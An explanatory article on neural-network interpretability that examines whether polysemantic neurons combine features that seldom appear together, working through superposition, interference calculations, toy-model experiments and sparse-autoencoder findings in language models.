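# Do polysemantic neurons mix features that rarely appear together? A test of superposition

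## Features, neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a much-cited example from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. This neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the three look alike in some way, the researchers generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared trait.

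Polysemantic neurons are odd because the same network also has neurons that respond to a curved edge at one orientation and, as far as anyone can tell, to very little else. Training can evidently produce specialized neurons, so why does it also produce polysemantic ones?

Polysemantic neurons may exist because the network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several. This explanation is called the superposition hypothesis. If it is right, features that share a neuron should seldom appear in the same input, because errors arise when they do.

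### Neurons and features

A network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinearity. The most common textbook nonlinearity is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The nonlinearity's output is the neuron's activation. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured the neurons of language models just after the nonlinearity. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

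A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "a car is in the image", but no definition satisfies everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and provisionally define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. The vagueness matters here because the number of features a neuron responds to depends on which features one lists beforehand. A neuron that is active for cats and dogs responds to two features if the list contains "cat" and "dog", but only one if it contains "furry pet" instead.

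A monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature, as the curve neurons seem to, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features.

Most work in this area assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. An active feature adds a multiple of its direction to the layer's activations, and the contributions of all active features add up. A feature's direction may involve a single neuron or many.

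Whether we should expect a feature to line up with a single coordinate depends on the layer. A word embedding is the table of number lists that a language model uses to represent words. If someone rotated all these lists and then rotated them back just before the next computation, the model would behave exactly as before, although every rotated coordinate would mean something different. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of the embedding to match a feature. When a layer applies a nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, its coordinates can no longer be rotated freely. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, and they keep the word "neuron" for its units. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it.

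### Three features in two dimensions

A layer can hold more directions than it has neurons, and the smallest useful case fits on a sheet of paper. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, work it out with colours. Take a layer of two units, linear ones, so that their values may be negative, and three features: red, green and blue. Perpendicular directions would keep the features entirely apart, but a plane has room for only two of those. The next best thing is to space three arrows of length one evenly, at 120 degrees:

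- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue: (−1/2, −√3/2)

We read a feature back by multiplying the layer's activations by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. An input of pure red at strength 1 gives a readout of 1 for red, but also −1/2 for green and −1/2 for blue, although neither colour is there. This is called interference, the effect of one feature's activity on the readout of another whose direction overlaps with it.

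No arrangement of three arrows in a plane improves on this. A classical result, the Welch–Rankin bound, is that the largest overlap among n directions of length one in d dimensions is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))), which is 1/2 for three features in two dimensions. Wider layers allow much smaller overlaps. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions the bound is about 0.03, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

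In the colour example, a ReLU on each readout removes the leakage completely, turning 1, −1/2, −1/2 into the correct 1, 0, 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this holds at any strength if only one feature is active.

Removing positive leakage also requires a negative bias. Suppose five features are represented by evenly spaced arrows in the plane, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. One active feature then leaks about −0.81 into two of the others, which the ReLU sets to zero, and about +0.31 into its two neighbours, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A bias of −0.31 on every readout brings the neighbours to zero as well, but it also lowers the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.69. Somewhat larger weights can correct this.

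This filtering is not enough when several features are active together. Red and green at full strength put the layer at (1/2, √3/2), and the readouts after the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which gives the right colours at half their strength. All three at full strength put it at (0, 0), the same point as black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less extreme collision, in which a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point. No readout can distinguish colours that share a point. But if at most two of the three colours are ever present at once, every point in the plane belongs to exactly one mixture.

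The arrangement depends on sparsity, or how often features are inactive. Many real features seem to be sparse. For example, most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, and most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove how much sparsity their version of the scheme needs. When the directions are as evenly spread as the Welch–Rankin bound allows, a ReLU readout with a suitable bias identifies any set of active features exactly, as long as their number is at most on the order of √d. If the active features are drawn at random, the limit rises to the order of d/log n, but success is then highly probable rather than guaranteed.

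### What training finds

The geometry shows that such codes can exist, and Elhage and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds them. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features through a narrow layer of linear units and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. With five features of unequal importance and two hidden units, the number of features represented depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the output ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions,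 whatever the sparsity.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, while still allowing the features to be read back.

Linear units have no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the hidden layer of a model with ten features and five neurons. When features were active on roughly 50% of inputs or more, every neuron was monosemantic, and the model left five features unrepresented. When they were active on between 20 and 50% of inputs, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight features. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features.

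Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can therefore occur in the same layer, and the more important features tend to get dedicated neurons. The details warrant some caution because the solutions shown are the best of a thousand training runs at each setting. They are better evidence of what low-error solutions look like than of what a single run will produce.

### Three notions that are easy to confuse

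A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. A feature has a distributed representation, in the sense used here, when its direction involves several neurons. In the model Gurnee and colleagues examined, for example, a combination of neurons represents the phrase "social security", and each of those neurons also responds to many other phrases. Superposition is a property of a whole layer and depends on the number of features in it.

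The literature does not distinguish superposition from distributed representation consistently. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a large language model, describes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that "distributed representation" covers two different strategies. In his example, objects have one of four colours and one of four shapes. A layer could have one neuron for each of the sixteen combinations, or one for each colour and each shape, eight in all, so that a green square activates two. People often call the second code distributed because it represents an object with several neurons, yet each neuron is monosemantic. Olah calls this code composition. A third code gives each combination its own on-off pattern across just four neurons. This is the most extreme form of superposition, and a later layer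 cannot in general pick out "green" from it with a weighted sum.

Some minimal layers, all with linear units, show how the three notions come apart.

| Layer | Does a unit respond to several features? | Does a feature involve several units? | Are there more features than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one unit each | No | No | No |
| The same two features, with both directions turned by 45 degrees | Yes | Yes | No |
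| Two features on a single unit, one positive and one negative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red, green and blue on two units | Yes | Yes, for green and blue | Yes |

Shi and colleagues use the case of a 45-degree rotation. Both units then respond to both features, so anyone inspecting them one at a time would report two polysemantic units. But the two feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating the layer back recovers two units that each respond to one feature, without losing information.

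### An implication that runs one way

A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. If every neuron responded to at most one feature, there could be no more features than neurons. So at least one neuron must be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two or more features.

Polysemanticity does not imply superposition, as the 45-degree case shows. Superposition is only one explanation for it. Lawrence Chan argues this at length in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which he wrote because he kept meeting researchers and grantmakers who treated the two as the same thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, repeats the warning. Training can also leave several features on one neuron because of the weights' random initial values, even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

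Even careful people can easily assume that superposition explains polysemanticity when they are only trying to describe it. Gurnee and colleagues do this when they set out their terms, calling polysemanticity a consequence of superposition. Chan suspects that superposition causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks, but concedes that he has not concretely demonstrated the alternatives in a real model. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

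Every candidate explanation predicts some polysemantic neurons, so counting them will not show which explanation is right, but examining which features they mix might. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature has no neuron of its own and is spread over several that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm, because the network can still retrieve the dog feature "as long as cars and dogs don't co-occur".

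That remark implies that features sharing a neuron should rarely appear together, but the cat-and-car neuron shows why this is hard to check by eye. Close-ups of cats and of car fronts presumably seldom appear in the same photograph, which fits the prediction, but cat faces and cat legs often appear together, which does not. Base rates are also a problem. Two independent features that are each active on one input in a hundred coincide on only one in ten thousand, so nearly any mixture of sparse features will combine features that rarely appear together. If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, which features should share one, and would finding such mixtures be evidence for superposition?

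## Why superposition should keep co-occurring features apart

The superposition hypothesis does not itself mention co-occurrence. It implies that features sharing a neuron seldom appear together only if we add some premises to it. The whole argument runs as follows:

- A layer has fewer neurons than there are useful features, so some features must either go unrepresented or have overlapping directions.
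- Overlap causes errors, and the errors that are hard to remove arise on inputs where both overlapping features are active.
- Training finds weights with low error, so features end up overlapping with others that are rarely active at the same time.
- Features with overlapping directions are the ones that share neurons.

The claim that networks have fewer neurons than features is the superposition hypothesis itself. The claim about errors has a fairly clean derivation, at least in simple models. The step from overlapping directions to shared neurons is much less well supported.

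### Two kinds of interference

Gurnee and colleagues divide interference into two kinds. Suppose features A and B are each either absent (0) or present (1), and their directions have length one and an overlap of 0.3. Before any correction, the readout for A can take four values.

| Features present | Readout for A | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
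| Both | 1.3 | 1 |

Alternating interference is the difficulty of telling which of two overlapping features is active when only one is active. Here, this is easy because it only requires separating 0.3 from 1. As with the pentagon, a bias of −0.3 and a somewhat larger weight turn 0.3 into 0 and keep 1 at 1.

Simultaneous interference is the error when both features are active on the same input. After the correction just described, the readout for A is about 1.43 instead of 1 when both are present. Removing this error requires a function that maps 0.3 to 0 and both 1 and 1.3 to 1. Such a function is flat at both ends, but a ReLU is flat only at the bottom. Subtracting one ReLU from another gives the right shape, but requires an extra neuron for each feature corrected this way.

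Alternating interference is more harmful when features vary in strength, because a readout of 0.3 could mean either that B is fully active or that A is weakly active. Gurnee and colleagues therefore argue that binary features are better suited to superposition than continuous ones. They note that toy models of continuous features tended to fit no more than five into two dimensions, while a later study of binary features fitted many more. They admit that this comparison is confounded, because the binary features in that study never occurred together.

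When features are sparse and independent, simultaneous interference has far fewer opportunities to arise than alternating interference. If A and B are independent and each is active on a share p of inputs, exactly one is active on 2p(1 − p) of inputs and both are active on p². At p = 0.01, that is 1.98% and 0.01%. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the same figures to explain why two sparse features can safely point in opposite directions. Halving p roughly halves the opportunities for alternating interference but cuts those for simultaneous interference to a quarter.

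The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, since a feature that appears half as often helps half as often. As features become rarer, the harm from alternating interference therefore stays about the same relative to the benefit, while the relative harm from simultaneous interference shrinks towards zero. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that whether superposition is worthwhile depends largely on simultaneous interference. This would explain why superposition appeared in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues only when features were sparse.

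The p² rate assumes that the two features are active independently. In general, simultaneous interference occurs at the joint rate, the share of inputs on which both features are active. Two features can each be rare and still have a joint rate close to p if they nearly always appear together. Interference therefore depends on which features have overlapping representations, as well as on how sparse the features are.

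Elhage and colleagues sort inputs by how many features are active and reach a similar conclusion. When features are very sparse, nearly all the error comes from inputs with one active feature or none. On an input with one active feature, a negative overlap adds no error, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative output to zero. Co-occurrence affects the error only on inputs with two or more active features.

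A real layer may have few inputs that activate only one feature. If it represents 10,000 features and each is active on 0.1% of inputs, an average of ten are active on each input. A feature then avoids much interference only if its direction overlaps noticeably with few others. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models often arranged features in small groups, with no interference between groups.

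### Two features on one unit

We can calculate the trade-off exactly in the smallest case, which has one linear unit and two binary features, A and B, each present on a share p of inputs. When present, A adds 1 to the unit's value h, and B subtracts 1. We recover A with ReLU(h) and B with ReLU(−h). Shi and colleagues work through this example for independent features, but the calculation extends easily to dependent ones.

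If only A is present, h is 1 and the two readouts are correctly 1 and 0. If only B is present, h is −1 and the readouts are correctly 0 and 1. If both are present, their contributions cancel, so h is 0 and both readouts are 0 when both should be 1. The squared error on such an input is 2, so the expected squared error is twice the joint rate P(A and B).

The alternative is to use the unit only for A and always answer 0 for B. The error is then 1 whenever B is present, so the expected squared error is p. With p = 0.01, the options compare as follows.

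| How often A is present when B is | Joint rate | Error if they share the unit | Error if B is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1% of the time (independence) | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 10% of the time | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Half the time | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Sharing gives a lower error than dropping B whenever 2 × P(A and B) is less than p, or equivalently when P(A given B) is below one half. Shi and colleagues note that always predicting B's average value would do slightly better than always predicting 0. At p = 0.01, this reduces the error of dropping B from 0.01 to 0.0099, which barely changes the threshold.

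A threshold of one half is so lenient that independent features with p = 0.01 could coincide almost fifty times as often and sharing would still be worthwhile. An exclusive partner (one that never appears with B) is better than an independent one by only 0.0002, or 2% of the benefit of representing B. So for rare features, the theory gives a strong reason not to share with a feature that often co-occurs, but almost no reason to prefer an exclusive partner to an independent one. Superposition would therefore be compatible with polysemantic neurons that mix rare features at random.

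The preference is stronger when one of the features is common. Suppose A is present on 30% of inputs and B on 0.1%. If they are independent, making them share a neuron adds 0.0006 to the loss, while dropping B adds 0.001, so interference when both are present cancels 60% of the benefit of representing B. If B instead shared a neuron with a feature that never appears alongside it, none of that benefit would be lost. We should therefore look for avoidance of co-occurring features mainly in neurons that combine a common feature with a rare one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons may exist, since even an important and common feature probably has some rare features that seldom appear with it. They add that rare features may be especially hard to detect.

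Whether sharing helps also depends on the importance of each feature. If an error on B counts only a tenth as much as an error on A, sharing helps only when A is present in less than about 9% of the inputs that contain B, because each collision also causes an error on the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one linear unit, varying sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on these settings, the models left out the second feature, represented it in the opposite direction to the first, or used the unit for it alone, with abrupt changes between these outcomes.

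The threshold of one half also depends on treating the two features symmetrically. Suppose that B subtracts only 0.1 from the unit and its readout multiplies by ten to compensate. Each feature is still read correctly when it appears alone. When both are present, h is 0.9, so A's readout is 0.9 and only B is lost. The squared error falls from 2 to 1.01, and sharing now reduces the overall error unless A is present on more than 99% of the inputs that contain B. However, B's readout also multiplies any small disturbance to the unit by ten.

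Elhage and colleagues found a similar lopsided arrangement in networks trained to compute absolute values. Nanda explains that one feature interferes with the other much more than the reverse, and a separate neuron suppresses the resulting error. When both features are active, the weaker one is lost. The exact point at which sharing stops helping is therefore not a robust prediction, but the ranking of partners is more robust because the error is proportional to the joint rate in both versions of the example.

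### Correlated features in trained toy models

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether training follows this ranking. They used the same kind of small model as before, with linear hidden units, but generated the features in sets. In a correlated set, a single random draw made either all the features active or all of them zero, and each active feature then took its own random strength between 0 and 1. They compare such a set to the fur, ears and eyes in a picture of an animal. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

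The first experiments used two hidden units so that the feature directions could be drawn on a plane. With two correlated pairs, the features within each pair were perpendicular, so they did not interfere with each other. To avoid positive overlap between the pairs as well, each feature must point opposite one from the other pair. With two anticorrelated pairs, the features within each pair pointed in opposite directions.

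Opposite directions suit features that are never active together, because two features represented this way interfere with each other when both are active. For example, if two correlated features point in opposite directions and are active at strengths 0.8 and 0.5, their readouts are 0.3 and 0.

With three correlated pairs in a plane, the members of each pair can still be perpendicular, but then some features from different pairs are at most 45 degrees apart and overlap strongly. The models instead arranged the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Elhage and colleagues summarize such results by saying that correlated features take perpendicular directions if possible, lie as close together as possible if not, and merge into one direction when space is tighter still. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, go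 further and argue that overlap between correlated features can help to reconstruct them.

A larger model, with two sets of ten correlated features and ten hidden units, also represented the features within each set in nearly perpendicular directions. Twenty directions cannot all be perpendicular in ten dimensions, so some features interfered, but almost entirely with features from the other set. In another model, with two sets of three features and three hidden units, training often ended with the six directions pointing to the corners of an octahedron, where opposite corners belonged to features from different sets.

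These are the most direct tests of the prediction, and they support it. But they cover only the extremes, in which features either always or never occur together. The calculation for one unit suggests that the effect should be easiest to see at these extremes. Most pairs of features in real data presumably lie in between.

The intermediate cases also affect whether comparing models can reveal polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues briefly consider training several models and checking which feature groupings change, which would work if neurons grouped features at random. They add that correlations strongly influence the grouping, so different models may well group the same features. That seems right for strong correlations. But many different groupings of rare, nearly independent features have almost the same error, so training could easily settle on different ones from run to run.

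### How features divide up a layer

An account of which features share should also explain why some features do not share at all. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the feature's direction, here of any length, the dot stands for multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding up, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and red, green and blue at 120 degrees have 2/3 each. The capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions.

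If more capacity never makes the error worse, then under the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Some features are so important that more capacity would reduce the error by more than this even when they have a whole dimension each, so they don't share. For others, the reduction would be smaller than this even if they had no capacity, so the layer leaves them out. Only the features in between are in superposition.

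Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each additional bit of capacity helped a feature more than the last, it would always be better to complete one feature than to start on two. Scherlis and colleagues show how sparsity produces diminishing returns in a model simple enough to solve. The task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with too few neurons, each of which squares its input. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best choice of bias gives an expected squared error of

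(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from representing features at the wrong strength, and the second is interference. Sparsity enters through k, the kurtosis, which measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. For these features, k equals the average of xᵢ⁴. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and sharing occurs in this model only when k exceeds 3.

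If a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, always at the same size but with a random sign, its kurtosis is 1/p. To exceed the threshold of 3, the feature must be active on less than a third of inputs. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 100, so misrepresenting a feature has a weight of 99 and interference a weight of 2. The most important feature that shares can then matter up to about fifty times as much as the least important one, compared with only twice as much at a kurtosis of 5.

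This is the same comparison of p with p², after scaling each rare feature up to a variance of 1. The product of two independent features' squares then averages 1, while the fourth power of a single feature averages 1/p.

Scherlis and colleagues assume that features appear independently, so their result explains how much a feature shares with others but not which others it shares with. A small extension of the algebra covers features that don't appear independently. If active features keep their random signs, each pair's interference term is multiplied by the rate at which the two features appear together, divided by p². For the same overlap, the penalty is therefore ten times as large for two features that appear together ten times as often as chance, and zero for two that never appear together.

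How cleanly a layer can separate co-occurring features may depend on its architecture. Scherlis and colleagues show that when a layer uses its capacity fully, its features fall into blocks and interfere only with features in the same block. The opposite pairs and pentagons that Elhage and colleagues describe are small blocks, so two features won't interfere if they belong to different ones. The model with squaring neurons always has a single large block, so its features cannot be separated this way, though two of them may still be perpendicular.

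### From linear units to neurons

The linear unit in the two-feature example could go negative, and its sign showed which feature was present. ReLU neurons have no negative activations, and the GELU neurons common in language models go only slightly below zero. If A and B both excite the same neuron, an activation of 1 could mean either feature is present. Resolving alternating interference, which caused no errors on the linear unit, therefore requires information from other neurons.

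The geometry also changes if features can only add to neurons' activations. The overlap between two directions is then a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it is zero only if the features share no neurons. Perpendicular features must therefore be on separate neurons, as the prediction requires, but exclusive features can no longer have opposite directions, which would be ideal for them. Without this restriction, perpendicular features can share all their neurons, for example when two features that are each aligned with one neuron are rotated together by 45 degrees. The experiments with correlated sets concern directions, so they do not directly show which features will share neurons.

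Gurnee and colleagues describe one way other neurons could help distinguish features that share a neuron. Suppose each of 100 neurons responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. If the network also represents which kind of text it is processing, later layers can combine that information with each neuron's activation to determine which of the two features is present. The 100 neurons can then represent 200 features, with only a little extra capacity needed to represent the type of text.

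This scheme depends on features being mutually exclusive far more than the linear unit did. It works because a text is hardly ever both Python code and a romance novel. Two rare features that are independent may appear in the same sorts of text, and then context does not help distinguish them. If networks disambiguate their neurons mainly by context, we should expect features on the same neuron to be much more mutually exclusive than the figures for rare features on a linear unit suggest.

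Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between storing features in superposition and computing with them, and say that the nonlinearities in computation add interference that is not fully understood. Nanda expects superposition to be harder in neurons than in linear units, because changing one feature affects all the others on the same neuron in a messy way, but he says he has no idea whether this makes it harder for networks in practice.

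A network could also identify each feature by a combination of neurons. The following code is a made-up example, but it resembles the sparsest solution in the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, where each of ten features had its own pair among five neurons. Suppose there are 45 binary features, one for each pair of ten neurons, and each feature adds 1 to both neurons in its pair. The readout for a feature adds the activations of its two neurons, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.

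When only one feature is active, this readout makes no errors. The active feature's neurons sum to 2, so its output is 1. Sixteen other features share one neuron with it, so their neurons sum to 1 and their outputs are 0. The remaining 28 features share no neurons with it, so their sums and outputs are both 0.

Now suppose two features that share no neuron are active. For example, one uses neurons 1 and 2 and the other uses neurons 3 and 4, so all four neurons have an activation of 1. Both features are read correctly, but the pairs 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4 also add up to 2, so four absent features appear to be present and the squared error is 4.

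If the two active features share a neuron, for example by using the pairs 1–2 and 1–3, neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and neurons 2 and 3 have 1 each. Both active features then read 2 instead of 1. The absent feature on 2–3 reads 1 instead of 0, as do the seven absent features that pair neuron 1 with one of the neurons 4 to 10. These ten errors of size 1 give a squared error of 10.

So far the code is consistent with the prediction, since features that often occur together do better on separate neurons. It can also be more accurate than dropping features. If the features are independent and each is active on 0.1% of inputs, the code's expected squared error is about 0.006, compared with 0.035 for giving ten features a neuron each and dropping the other 35.

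But the preference reverses if neurons saturate, so that no activation exceeds 1. The error for features without a common neuron is still 4, while the error for features that share one falls from 10 to 1. In the shared case, neurons 1, 2 and 3 now all have an activation of 1, so the active features are read correctly and the only mistake is the absent feature on 2–3. Sharing produces fewer mistakes because three active neurons form only three pairs, one of which is an absent feature, whereas four active neurons form six pairs, four of which are absent features.

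The preference can reverse even in neurons that do not saturate, such as ReLU and GELU neurons. This happens if each readout also subtracts half the total activation of the eight neurons outside its pair, which a later layer can do with negative weights. Inputs with one active feature are still read perfectly. When two active features are on separate neurons, both read 0 and no false features appear, so the error is 2. When they share a neuron, both read 1.5, again without false features, so the error is 0.5.

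| Readout | Error if two active features share a neuron | Error if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pair, minus 1 | 10 | 4 |
| The same, with neurons that saturate at 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same without saturation, also subtracting half of all other activations | 0.5 | 2 |

The last reversal happens because sharing a neuron leaves more information in the activations. If neurons 1 to 4 each have an activation of 1, the active features could be 1–2 and 3–4, 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3, and no readout can distinguish these three cases. Activations of 2, 1 and 1 on neurons 1, 2 and 3 can come only from 1–2 and 1–3. The simplest readout wastes this information, but negative weights recover some of it.

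Whether superposition should keep co-occurring features on separate neurons depends on the code and on how later layers read it. A neuron whose features often appear together would count against the simplest version of this code, but we would expect such a neuron under the other two.

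## When superposition groups features that do appear together

The pair code is an invented example, but training can also put co-occurring features close together. Elhage and colleagues found this with three correlated pairs of very sparse features, which formed a hexagon. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually merged into its principal components, and in the densest settings the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis.

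Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, ranked by how much variation each captures. For two features a and b that are always active together, the first component is their sum, (a + b)/√2, and the second is their difference, (a − b)/√2. A model with only one dimension for the pair keeps the sum and discards the difference.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose that whenever the pair is active, a and b each have their own random strength between 0 and 1, as in these experiments. There are three obvious ways to use a single dimension.

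| Use of the dimension | Readouts for a and b | Average squared error when the pair is active |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the two | (a + b)/2 for both | 1/12 |
| Represent only a | a and 0 | 1/3 |
| Point them in opposite directions | a − b and b − a, with negative values set to 0 | 1/3 |

Opposite directions, which are ideal for features that never appear together, are no better here than dropping one feature. Merging the two features has a quarter of that error. It preserves whether both are present but loses which is stronger.

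A merged pair of features isn't in superposition, because no readout can recover their strengths separately. Elhage and colleagues describe principal component analysis and superposition as complementary strategies. Correlation between features favours principal component analysis, sparsity favours superposition, and features that are both correlated and sparse lead to a mixture of the two.

### Interference that helps

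Prieto and colleagues argue that correlated features can overlap with much less error in realistic data. In the toy data, the difference between the members of a pair varied widely, so discarding it caused a large error. Words in ordinary text vary together in more complicated ways, and a layer can use this without merging them.

Their test bed, Bag-of-Words Superposition, uses WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took its 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words, and divided the text into blocks of 20 records (lines or paragraphs). Each word is a feature, set to 1 if the word appears anywhere in the block and 0 otherwise. This gave about 1.6 million training examples. A model with the same design as Elhage and colleagues' then compressed the 10,000 values into far fewer linear units and reconstructed them. The features are known in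 advance, as in a toy model, but their correlations come from real text.

The readout of feature i in such a model is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is the feature's value, wᵢ its direction and bᵢ a bias. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If features are sparse and nearly independent, the interference is essentially noise that the model has to filter out.

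Interference is more useful when the features' covariance has low rank. The covariance is a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together, and it has low rank if a small number of underlying quantities determine all the features. If each feature is measured from its average, the best model without a ReLU projects the data onto as many principal components as it has hidden units. This reconstructs every feature perfectly if the rank is no greater than the number of units. The interference on feature i is then constructive, and equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ, the part missing from the feature's own signal. For example, a feature whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 gets 30% of its readout from itself and the other 70% from features that vary with it.

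Text has only approximately low rank, so some harmful interference remains. The ReLU and a negative bias can suppress much of it, which means a single model can use both mechanisms, even for the same word. When "Beatles" was the only active word, for example, the model barely reconstructed it. In real blocks, the model captured more than half of the word's variation, because the band members' surnames and other related words contributed to the readout. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation blocks that contained "Beatles". In blocks with similar words but no "Beatles", the negative bias kept the readout low.

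Grouping features this way makes the model reconstruct words badly in unusual contexts. "Christmas" on its own gave a readout of only 0.2 instead of 1, because the model relied on words such as "December" to supply the rest. A list of all twelve months does not produce a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancel.

### Why weight decay matters

Most language model training uses weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Prieto and colleagues show that this sum differs greatly between the two ways of handling interference.

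Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours overlap between correlated features, especially in narrow layers. Filtering out interference requires feature directions with a length of about 1, since shorter ones would weaken the signal, so the sum is roughly the number of features represented. For projection onto principal components, the sum equals the number of hidden units, however many features there are. With 10,000 words and 200 units, the sum is about 10,000 for filtering every word and 200 for projection. This comparison ignores accuracy, and projection is accurate only to the extent that the data have low rank.

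In a small experiment with 12 features, the arrangement of the features depended on the number of hidden units. Each feature represented a month, and neighbouring months tended to be active together. With fewer than six hidden units, the ReLU model arranged the months in a circle, so months that often appeared together had similar directions. From six units upwards, it used pairs of opposite directions, in line with the original prediction. Twelve features form six such pairs, which need exactly six dimensions, so the model seems to have switched to pairs once it had enough dimensions for them. With 12 units, every month had its own perpendicular direction. The transition may be more gradual than this, since an appendix reports a close match with the purely linear model only at two and three units.

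The models of Wikipedia text showed a similar effect. With 200 units, words formed distinct clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 units but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. This evidence comes mostly from flattened maps of the word directions, which can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

The change also happens at different widths for different words. As the layer grew wider, the months became nearly perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement. Although the setting was chosen to display constructive interference, in one model with 800 units a linear readout could recover only the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU.

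Many of the clustered words were hardly represented. Even words for which the model captured less than 30% of the variation appeared near related words. A rare medical term may appear near other medical terms simply because the model reconstructs it from the context, without keeping enough information to recover the term itself. Superposition also requires that each feature can be recovered, so finding two correlated features close together isn't enough to show that both are in superposition.

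Prieto and colleagues reproduced the main findings on a second collection of web text and in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models. But they trained the transformer to list the words that had already appeared, which is close to the original bag-of-words task, so the transformer result is weaker evidence about models that predict the next word.

### Similar directions in language models

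The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to reconstruct a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. The estimated features are called latents. If correlated features overlap in real models, latents with similar directions should tend to be active together.

Li, Michaud and colleagues tested this in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) using Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They took a dictionary of about 16,000 latents from the middle of the model and ran 50,000 documents through it. They counted two latents as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then grouped the latents once by co-occurrence and once by the similarity of their directions.

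The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above that of randomly shuffled labels. A classifier predicted a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction better than from a random direction, by 74 standard deviations. One group was mostly active on code and mathematics, and its latents lay close together. Li and colleagues also found that individual latents with more similar directions had more correlated activity, though this was less clear in the model's first layer.

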